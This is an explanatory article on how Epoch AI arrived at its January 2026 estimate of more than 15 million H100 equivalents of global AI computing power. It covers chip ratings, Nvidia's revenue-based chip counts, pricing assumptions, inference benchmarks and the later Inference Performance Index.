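# Epoch AI's estimate of global AI computing power: how 15 million H100 equivalents was reached and how to read it

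## What Epoch AI published in January 2026

On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, released a public database of AI chip sales and an estimate of the world's AI computing power. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, puts the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. This means that the AI chips sold up to then could together do as much arithmetic, at their rated top speed, as 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. At full power the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Buyers were spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter on them. The electricity and cost figures cover only the chips, not the networks and data centers around them.

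The 15 million figure measures computing power in H100 equivalents, not the number of physical chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Many of those chips are weaker than an H100, and some are much stronger. The two measures are easy to confuse, especially since computing power had itself grown to around 20 million H100 equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With one million H100 equivalents, a company could simultaneously run dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

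### AI chips and what they do

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a data-center processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, and using it takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. An AI chip can do many more of these operations at once than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's chips are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips for computer graphics. Google's are called TPUs (tensor processing units), and Amazon's are called Trainium and Inferentia.

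To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts its numbers slightly at each step, often for weeks on thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Most AI chips can do both, although Google makes some TPUs mainly for inference. Epoch AI's total includes all of them without dividing them by use, so it does not show how much computing goes into training new models.

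The companies that design AI chips mostly do not make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI counts chips by designer. If TSMC makes an Nvidia chip, Dell builds it into a server and Microsoft buys the server, the chip appears once in the database, under Nvidia.

The 15 million figure is a stock, meaning it covers all chips sold to date rather than those sold in one period. Epoch AI calculates it by adding up quarterly sales. "Sold" means delivered and ready to install, so some of the chips may not yet be running in a data center. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, reasoning that AI hardware lasts several years and that sales have grown so fast that the oldest chips make up little of the total.

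Epoch AI uses the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a familiar chip is easier to picture than a count of operations. Fifteen million H100s can perform about 3 × 10²² operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the short number format Epoch AI uses to compare chips. By the time of the announcement, the H100 was already an old chip, and the newer B300 supplied most of the computing power Nvidia was selling.

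### Who made the database and what it covers

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models. They founded the organization after the success of their 2022 paper on the computing used in training, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Epoch AI's other databases include ones on AI models, data centers and the companies that own the chips.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) sets out the data and methods. Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman are the database's named authors. John Croxton also collected data for it, and You and Somala wrote the documentation. The documentation's ready-made citation is dated January 2025, which is evidently a mistake, since the data include sales from late 2025 and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the release to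 8 January 2026.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* names the grantmaker Coefficient Giving as by far the largest donor, with $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI does no lobbying, but it takes on projects for AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Google is therefore a client as well as a designer of chips that Epoch AI counts. There is no sign that this has biased the figures, and outsiders can check much of them because Epoch AI publishes the data, along with its code for Nvidia, AMD and Google. Its two largest corrections since the launch also went in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a 36% increase in the estimated computing power of Google's chips in January 2026 and, in March, a cut in the count of Amazon's main chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

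At launch the database covered five designers. The starting years differ because the evidence gets thinner further back.

| Designer | Chips counted | Estimates begin | Main public evidence on sales at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-center GPUs | 2022 | Quarterly revenue from computing products; a statement by the chief executive on total shipments |
| Google | TPU | 2023 | AI revenue of Broadcom, the company that supplies the TPUs to Google |
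| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | 2024 | Size of known data centers that use Trainium; some analysts' estimates |
| AMD | Instinct | 2024 | Data-center revenue, which mixes AI chips with ordinary processors |
| Huawei | Ascend | 2024 | Outside analysts' estimates |

Epoch AI has since added a sixth designer, the Chinese company Cambricon, according to its *Methodology*. The database leaves out gaming GPUs, which some people use for AI, and chips for self-driving cars. It also omits smaller makers of AI chips because Epoch AI believes the original five designers account for the large majority of the world's capacity.

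The late starting years leave out little computing power. In an earlier Epoch AI series on Nvidia's chips, which goes back to the 2010s, the stock at the end of 2021 is about 3.3 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. An H100 does 989 trillion of those operations a second, so everything from before 2022 comes to roughly a third of a million H100 equivalents, or about 2% of 15 million.

A gap at the end of the period probably matters more. When Epoch AI made the estimate, Nvidia's accounts ran only to October 2025. The launch total of "more than 15 million" was therefore cautious, since it appears to miss about two months of sales by the largest seller, when its sales were higher than ever.

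Epoch AI says the database is meant for understanding AI progress and the effects of AI on society, not for industry or financial analysis. That purpose explains some of Epoch AI's choices, such as going into more detail on designers with a larger share of the total. Where a company's financial quarters do not match the calendar, Epoch AI spreads the sales evenly over the period. This is harmless for a world total, but it makes the numbers less dependable for an investor who wants to know how many chips Nvidia sold in a particular quarter. Epoch AI also warns against treating the unrounded entries as precise.

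### Why the number has to be an estimate

No public register of AI chips exists, and most designers do not publish how many they sell. Listed companies must report revenue, but they choose how finely to break it down. Nvidia discloses the most. It reports quarterly revenue from computing products, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given rounded totals for two generations of chips. AMD reports one figure for everything it sells to data centers. Google buys TPUs for its own use and rents out time on them, so there were no outside sales of TPUs up to the launch.

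Epoch AI therefore gives most of its counts as a central estimate with a 90% interval, the range that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In most cases, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Amazon figures. The March correction supported its low confidence in the Amazon figures, because the corrected count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is well below the range of 2 to 3 million that Epoch AI considered plausible at launch.

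### Earlier counts

Epoch AI had done similar work in October 2024, when *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) estimated how much computing power each large company owned. It started from Nvidia's data-center revenue, $111 billion over the ten quarters to July 2024, and attributed 80–85% of that, or about $90 billion, to AI chips. It then divided by price, treating every chip from 2022 as an A100 (the H100's predecessor, at $10,000–15,000) and every later one as an H100 (at $20,000–40,000), which gave roughly 3 million H100 equivalents. As a rough check, $90 billion buys 3 million chips at about $30,000 each.

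You and Owen used data from two semiconductor research firms to estimate that Google's TPUs were equivalent to at least 600,000 H100s. Together with its Nvidia chips, these probably gave Google more AI computing power than any other company, a result The Decoder highlighted in *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*. You and Owen left out all other chip designers and saw no public evidence that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft had installed their own chips on a large scale. That now looks wrong for Amazon, because the research firm Omdia later estimated that the company had deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024, though many of these were weak older models.

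Late in 2024 an independent writer posted a tally by company that came out close to Epoch AI's. The writer estimated that by the end of that year Microsoft had 750,000 to 900,000 H100 equivalents and Google had 1 to 1.5 million. The agreement is weaker support for either estimate than it seems, because Josh You of Epoch AI had commented on a draft and the writer expected that both estimates used much of the same evidence.

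In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of Nvidia chips in a different way. It started with a list of known clusters and the chips in each. These clusters accounted for only about 20% of Nvidia's revenue, so Epoch scaled the numbers up to match the full revenue, assuming that the unknown clusters had the same mix of chips. It also subtracted chips that had probably failed, using an average life of five years. The total was 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹. Dividing the total by the speed of one H100 gives about 4 million H100 equivalents.

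The same series reaches 2.4 million in the second quarter of 2024 and 3.1 million in the third, which fits the October estimate of 3 million reasonably well. But both estimates depend on Nvidia's revenue, so an error in estimating how much of that revenue came from chips would have made both wrong.

The 2026 database adds Amazon, AMD and Huawei to the February 2025 estimate. It also counts each main Nvidia model separately instead of assuming that every Nvidia chip was an A100 or an H100. This change was necessary because Nvidia was now selling chips that were much more powerful than the H100. The database also includes cost and electricity use, and gives results for each quarter. It is cruder than the earlier estimate in one respect, because it doesn't subtract failed chips.

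Because of these differences, the increase from 4 million to 15 million does not measure growth. The smaller number covers only Nvidia, which accounted for about two thirds of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, or roughly 10 million of the 15 million. A fairer comparison is between 4 million at the end of 2024 and 10 million about ten months to a year later, though it is still rough because the two estimates come from different methods.

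### The steps of the estimate

Epoch AI first rates each chip model against the H100, then counts the chips. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by average price, and for Google, it divides the company's payments to Broadcom by a modeled price. Amazon's count started from known data centers, and Huawei's comes from analysts' figures. Epoch AI multiplies each count by the chip's rating, adds up the results to get the total, and uses quarterly sales to work out how fast the total grows. It calculates electricity from the chips' power ratings and cost from their prices. Finally, it uses separate datasets to divide the total among owners, users and countries.

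## Converting different chips into one unit

A Google TPU v7 can do almost twelve times as much arithmetic per second as a TPU v5e, so a plain count of chips is a poor guide to computing power. Epoch AI therefore weights each chip by its speed:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

H100e is short for H100 equivalents. "Peak" means the top speed in the maker's specifications. "Dense" distinguishes this speed from the "sparse" speed that makers also advertise, which is usually twice as high. A chip reaches its sparse speed only when half the numbers in one set of inputs are zeros arranged in a regular pattern. Nvidia lists the H100's dense speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second and its sparse speed as 3,958 trillion. Using another chip's sparse speed in the formula would therefore usually double its H100e count.

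Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the TPU v7 as its example. The chip performs about 4,614 trillion operations per second, 2.33 times as many as an H100, so one million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits, performs only 296 trillion, so one million H20s count as 150,000 H100e. In the data Epoch AI published in late January 2026, about 1.5 million H20s add 220,000 H100e to the world total.

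Those data list the number of chips and their H100e, so dividing H100e by the number of chips gives the ratio for each chip model. Multiplying that ratio by 1,979 gives the speed that Epoch AI must have used. Epoch AI added Cambricon's Siyuan 590 later. The Huawei and Cambricon ratios are less certain than the others because those chips' specifications are less certain.

| Chip | Designer | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
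|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 624 | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 296 | 0.15 |
| B200, B300 | Nvidia | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| TPU v4 | Google | 275 | 0.14 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 393 | 0.20 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 1,836 | 0.93 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 4,614 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 1,330 | 0.67 |
| MI250X | AMD | 383 | 0.19 |
| MI300X | AMD | 2,615 | 1.32 |
| MI355X | AMD | 5,033 | 2.54 |
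| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 1,500 | about 0.77 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | about 510 | 0.26 |

The ratio for the B200 is slightly high. Nvidia sells a faster version in large racks and a slower one in ordinary eight-chip servers, and Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 trillion operations per second matches the faster one. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which implies 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers and a ratio of 2.27. If half of all B200s were the slower version, Epoch AI's figure for their total computing power would be about 5% too high, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

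### Why Epoch AI uses 8-bit arithmetic and the H100

AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths, most often 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and chips can usually process them faster. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that developers now widely use this length for inference and the major AI labs also use it for training.

Using a reference chip other than the H100 would change every number by the same factor and leave all comparisons the same. For example, 15 million H100 equivalents would be about 6 million B200 equivalents.

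Epoch AI accepts a chip's 8-bit speed on either integers or floating-point numbers. Floating-point numbers cover a much wider range of sizes, which makes them better for training. The A100 can do fast 8-bit arithmetic only on integers, so its rating reflects a speed that developers could rarely use for training. This doesn't distort the rating in practice, because the A100 has about 0.32 times the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers too.

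### When another measure changes the ranking

Halving the number of bits used for each number usually doubles a chip's speed, so most chips are about as fast relative to the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. Epoch AI therefore argues that the choice between the two rarely matters.

Some older chips are exceptions because they run 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 16-bit. Google rates the TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, and AMD rates the MI250X at 383 trillion in both. If Epoch AI used 16-bit arithmetic, these chips' ratios to the H100 would double to 0.28 and 0.39. The TPU v4 would then rank above the TPU v5e, and the MI250X above the A100. But Epoch AI counts so few of these two chips that the change would add less than 50,000 H100e to the total.

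Switching the comparison to 4-bit arithmetic would change the count much more. The H100 has no fast 4-bit mode, so it runs 4-bit models at its 8-bit speed or slower. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and the B300 at 13,500 trillion. Dividing these by the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion gives ratios of about 4.5 and 6.8, so the B300 would no longer count the same as the B200. The January data include about 2.5 million of these two chips, which count as 6.4 million H100e. With the 4-bit ratios, they would count as nearly 14 million.

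There is a reasonable case for using 4-bit ratios to estimate how much inference the world's chips can do, since many companies now run large models in that format. The case is weaker for a total that also covers training, where developers generally need more precision. Epoch AI's 8-bit measure is a compromise between the two uses, and it rates the newest Nvidia chips lower than a measure of inference alone would.

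Another option is total processing performance, the measure US export rules use, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed each time the number of bits halves has the same score in every format, so for most chips this measure gives the same ratios as Epoch AI's. Where the scores differ, the export rules take the highest. The TPU v4 would get its 16-bit score and the B300 its 4-bit score, which is about 50% above the B200's.

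### Why rated speed is not delivered speed

Epoch AI describes H100e as an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice is its utilization. The ratios between chips become misleading when one kind of chip has higher utilization than another, and this depends heavily on the task. If every chip ran at 40% of its peak, the ratios would stay the same.

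Memory speed often limits inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again. According to *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, an H100 can do 591 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. But writing a token for one user takes only about two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Serving many users at once keeps them busier because the chip reads the model once for all of them, but memory speed remains the limit up to about 300 simultaneous requests. The chip can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together, so a prompt of about 2,000 tokens is enough to make arithmetic the limit, as it usually is in training.

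The H20 is a good example of how much the task matters. It has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but better memory. In its original version it holds 96 gigabytes and can read 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. A rough calculation from these specifications gives the following:

| Task | H20's speed relative to an H100 |
|---|---|
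| Writing tokens for 20 users at once | 1.2 |
| Writing tokens for 100 users at once | 0.44 |
| Reading long prompts | 0.15 |

The calculation assumes that both chips reach their rated speeds, and it includes only the time spent reading the model's weights. It shows that the H100e ratio of 0.15 is right for tasks whose speed depends on arithmetic but far too low for some inference. Since the H20 is made for the Chinese market, H100e probably understates how much inference China's chips can do.

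A chip's memory capacity matters as well as its memory speed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that many benchmarks now use, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. At 4 bits each, they take up 800 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s holds only 640 gigabytes, so the model does not fit. Eight B300s hold over 2,100 gigabytes, based on SemiAnalysis' figure of 268 usable gigabytes per chip. But Epoch AI's formula rates the B300 the same as the B200, which has 180 gigabytes. It also rates the H200, which has 141 gigabytes, the same as the H100, which has 80.

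The extra memory is especially useful for agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each step adds to a long history that the model needs for the next one. The chip keeps its intermediate results in memory to avoid processing the whole history again. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of inference services.

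*Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran recorded coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. With only the chips' own memory, which was too small to hold all the intermediate results, the server spent 60% of its prompt-reading work on text it had already processed. When they added shared storage for those results, the same chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA has an interest in this result, but the effect is large, and the server's H100e rating was the same in both cases.

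Links between chips also affect performance. Many large models contain "experts", parts that each handle some of the tokens. Companies spread the experts over many chips, so each token has to travel between chips to reach the right ones. The fastest links connect only eight chips in an ordinary server but 72 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks, which lets a company spread a model much more widely without long delays. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a summary of tests in Patel, Quilici and Shan's *InferenceX v2* (2026), reports that these racks performed up to 100 times as well as H100s. That is a best case, but it is far above the ratio of 2.53.

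Software can change performance even when the hardware stays the same. The Decoder reports that Nvidia made one system 2.7 times faster on a standard inference benchmark through software alone. The summary of *InferenceX v2* describes a larger gain from software that proposes several tokens at once and then checks them in a single step. For users who wanted 150 tokens per second, this cut the cost on GB300 chips from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. A chip's H100e rating is fixed, so each H100e represents more useful work as software improves.

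### How the ratios compare with benchmarks

Benchmarks measure delivered speed, but the result depends on how quickly each user expects an answer. Nexithon Technologies gives an example from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. A system handling 1,536 requests at once produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total but only 32 for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to about 800. A comparison between chips therefore has to use the same speed per user, and choosing a different speed can reverse which chip comes out ahead.

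SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* does this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with results up to July 2026. The table compares these results with the H100e ratios. It also includes an older test of Llama 2 70B, a much smaller model, from Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*. MLPerf is a set of benchmarks run by an industry consortium. Wccftech labels the Llama results as part of MLPerf's open division, where companies may alter the model, so they are less comparable than MLPerf's standard results.

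| Chips compared | Test | Ratio by H100e | Measured ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 to B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100 tokens per second per user | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| B300 to B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 75 tokens per second per user | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MI355X to B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100 tokens per second per user | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| MI355X to B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 75 tokens per second per user | 1.01 | 0.36 |
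| MI355X to B200 | Llama 2 70B | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| B200 to H200 | Llama 2 70B | 2.53 | 2.10 |

On the small, older model, the B200's advantage over the H200 was fairly close to its rating. The other results vary much more. SemiAnalysis found that the B300 was 65% faster than the B200 when users needed 100 tokens per second, but slightly slower at 75. Software may explain part of this difference, because the B200 ran Nvidia's own program for serving models and the B300 ran an open-source one. Comparing whole racks of 72 chips is fairer. Nvidia's GB300 rack ran the DeepSeek-R1 model up to 1.4 times as fast as its GB200 rack, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. This gain doesn't show up in H100e, which counts the chips in the two racks as equal.

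AMD's MI355X has almost the same rating as the B200, but it was well behind on DeepSeek V4 Pro and ahead on Llama 2 70B. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) reports that the MI355X produced up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200. A cloud company that specializes in AMD chips supplied the MI355Xs for that test. Because this comparison includes cost, the MI355X can come out ahead even where the B200 produces more tokens per chip, as it did in some of Signal65's tests.

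These results don't point to a simple correction for H100e, because an adjustment that fits one model and speed would be wrong for another. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a university benchmark of agent tasks, reaches a similar conclusion about ranking chips: "There is no single winner to crown." It reports the trade-offs between cost, speed and accuracy instead of one score.

### The Inference Performance Index

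Epoch AI has since built a second measure specifically for inference, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li (2026) introduced it on 9 November in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed suggests.

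The index estimates how much inference a chip can do on a fixed set of agent tasks, and uses the GB300 as its unit. In effect, it keeps the structure of the H100e formula and replaces the ratio of arithmetic speeds:

GB300 equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's modeled inference capacity ÷ the GB300's)

The modeled capacity depends on trade-offs among the number of requests a chip serves at once, the speed each user gets, and the total number of tokens the chip produces per second. The index holds the tasks fixed, so differences in score come from the hardware, not from changes in what users ask for.

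The new measure greatly widens the gap between old and new chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that one GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is 2.5 times as high. One million H100s would therefore count as 40,000 GB300 equivalents by inference capacity, compared with 400,000 by 8-bit speed.

The index also gives the same silicon different scores in different systems. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, mainly because of the links between chips. The B300 in that server therefore equals roughly 13 H100s. Of the GB300's total factor of 25, arithmetic speed accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the larger group of linked chips for 1.9. Memory and the other features in Epoch AI's model account for the remaining factor of about five.

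Separate measurements make the surprisingly high factor of 25 plausible. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding-agent sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. TechDefused reports that in the first results, the GB300 rack supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as a server with H200s. The gap per chip would be larger, since a GB300 uses more power than an H200. Forkast reports that Nvidia helped develop this benchmark, so it is not fully independent evidence. The 20-fold figure is also the best result rather than a typical one.

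The index is still a model and covers only one kind of work. It suits questions about how many agents the world's chips could run. H100e is better for training and other work limited mainly by arithmetic, and it is much easier to reproduce because it needs only one published specification for each chip.

### Inference capacity has grown faster than computing power

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 18 November 2026) combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. The world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as much of this work as a year earlier.

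The likely reason is that the mix of chips has changed. Newer chips have more memory and better links for each unit of arithmetic, and H100e counts neither. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that GB200 and GB300 chips supplied roughly 40% of the world's rated computing power at the end of 2025. If all of them did as much inference per H100e as the GB300, and every other chip did only as much as the H100, the GB200 and GB300 chips would supply about 87% of the world's capacity for agentic inference. The true share must be lower, because other recent chips also do better than the H100, but it is probably well above 40%.

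Growth in H100e therefore understates growth in the number of agents the world can run. The 4.6-fold increase does not apply to training, for which the 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic is the better guide.

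## Counting Nvidia's chips from its revenue

Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of the world total, so an error in its count matters more than an error in anyone else's. Epoch AI works backward from Nvidia's quarterly revenue to the number of chips:

chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of hardware revenue ÷ its average selling price

Nvidia's quarterly accounts divide its data-center revenue into compute, which is mostly AI chips and the servers around them, and networking, which is the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips. Epoch AI uses only the compute revenue.

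| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate months | Data-center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters | February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

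Nvidia gave no explicit networking figure for fiscal 2023, so Epoch AI estimated that year's compute revenue by assuming it was 75% of data-center revenue. This assumption has little effect on the total, because about 80% of the $264 billion in the last column comes from the two most recent rows.

The count uses Nvidia's compute revenue line, not the revenue of its larger "Compute & Networking" business segment. The segment brought in $50.9 billion in the quarter from August to October 2025, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, while the compute line was $43.0 billion. Using the segment's revenue for that quarter would give 18% too many chips.

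To get the hardware share of Nvidia's compute revenue, Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. In 2024 these services brought in about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in compute revenue. Cloud revenue has to be excluded because it is rent, and Nvidia's cloud runs mostly on chips that Nvidia sold to other companies and rents back, which were already counted when they were sold.

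Epoch AI then divides the remaining revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales. It groups the H200 with the H100, and the little-sold B100 with the B200. It treats sales of the L40, a weaker data-center chip from 2023, as zero, so it counts any L40 revenue as extra chips of other models.

### What Nvidia charges for a chip

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its main AI chips. Large buyers negotiate discounts, prices change over a chip's life, and press reports often don't make clear whether a price is for a chip or for a share of a server. Epoch AI therefore uses a range for each chip's average price. Individual customers may pay prices outside this range, since it covers only uncertainty about the average. Epoch AI notes in its work on who owns the chips that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, pay less than the average customer.

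| Chip | Period | Range for the average price | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,300 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,700 |
| H800 (for China) | 2022–2023 | $25,000–35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20 (for China) | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
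| H20 (for China) | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200, priced as GB200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300, priced as GB300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product. Geometric means suit the model because Epoch AI treats Nvidia's prices as log-normally distributed, so a price of 1.2 times the middle value is about as likely as a price of the middle value divided by 1.2.

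The evidence for the H100's price is fairly good for 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, after a recent price cut, and elsewhere gave $24,000 as the average for both the H100 and the H200. In 2025 it estimated that the largest buyers paid $190,000 for an eight-chip server, or less than $24,000 per chip. The 2023 price is less certain because buyers were competing for scarce chips. SemiAnalysis reported a price of about $24,000 in May of that year, but Epoch AI could not find anyone else who had seen H100s sold that cheaply.

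Most of these reports give prices below the middle of Epoch AI's range for the same year. Epoch AI set its range higher partly because of the H200, which has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra memory adds around $1,000 to the production cost. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75% of its selling price, so this corresponds to about $4,000 in price. Epoch AI also raised the range because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, and because higher prices better fit a sales total that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed.

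Epoch AI had two ways to estimate the price of a B200. One was to look for the price of a single chip, which Huang put at $30,000 to $40,000 in March 2024. The other was to start from the cost of making the chip, which Epoch AI estimated at about $6,400. At a gross margin of 75 to 80%, that would mean a price of $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI trusts this second figure less because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on the B200 specifically.

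Epoch AI's other method started with the price of a GB200 NVL72, the rack of 72 B200s in which Nvidia sells most of these chips. SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 to $3.5 million per rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Epoch AI allowed for parts of the rack that don't count as compute revenue and arrived at $35,000 to $40,000 per chip. It then widened this range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

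The B300 costs more, mainly because it has about 100 gigabytes more memory. At $15 per gigabyte and a 75% margin, that adds $6,000 to the price. Other evidence suggests a premium of 10 to 20%. HSBC put the B300 version of the rack at $3 million, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million for each of its racks. Epoch AI applied this premium to the GB200 price range and got $38,000 to $49,000.

### Revenue from servers and networking

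The price in the formula has to be the compute revenue Nvidia receives for each chip it ships. When Nvidia sells a complete server, this is higher than the price of the chip alone, because the revenue also covers processors, memory boards and other parts. Dividing that revenue by the price of a bare chip would overcount the chips.

For the H100, the effect was probably modest. In one cost breakdown, a complete eight-chip server, including networking, cost 38% more than its chips. But most customers bought servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which buy the chips from Nvidia and add the rest themselves. A 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of its data-center revenue. At a 38% premium, the other parts in those servers would make up only 5 or 6% of data-center revenue. Epoch AI allows for this amount in the price ranges instead of subtracting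 it. This is simpler, but it makes it hard to see how much of a range is due to servers.

Networking creates the opposite problem. Nvidia books the networking part of an NVL72 rack's price as networking revenue, which the model leaves out, so dividing compute revenue by the full rack price would give too few chips. Networking made up 18% of data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2025, and Epoch AI treats this as a rough upper limit on networking's share of the rack price. Subtracting the full 18% from SemiAnalysis' rack prices leaves about $36,000 to $40,000 per chip, close to the range Epoch AI chose before widening it.

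This adjustment has become more important as Nvidia sells more racks. Its networking revenue reached $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 162% from a year earlier, and Nvidia attributed the increase to the links inside GB200 and GB300 systems.

### One quarter worked through

The last quarter in the January estimate, 28 July to 26 October 2025, is a good test of the method. Nvidia's compute revenue was $43.03 billion. Subtracting 3%, the middle of Epoch AI's range for software and cloud, leaves $41.7 billion.

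VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's call with investors gives enough detail to divide this revenue by chip. Hopper chips brought in about $2 billion, and H20 sales were only about $50 million, small enough to ignore. The remaining $39.7 billion came from Blackwell chips, and the GB300 made up about two thirds of that. This fits Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which names the GB300 as the main source of growth in compute revenue.

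| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.5 billion | $43,200 | 614,000 | 2.53 | 1.55 million |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,200 | 356,000 | 2.53 | 0.90 million |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $25,700 | 78,000 | 1.00 | 0.08 million |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million | | 2.53 million |

Epoch AI's published data imply almost the same result for this quarter: 630,000 B300s, 338,000 B200s, and 82,000 H100s and H200s, or 2.53 million H100e in total. A reader can therefore reproduce the model with a calculator, but the agreement doesn't show that the result is right, because both calculations use the same prices.

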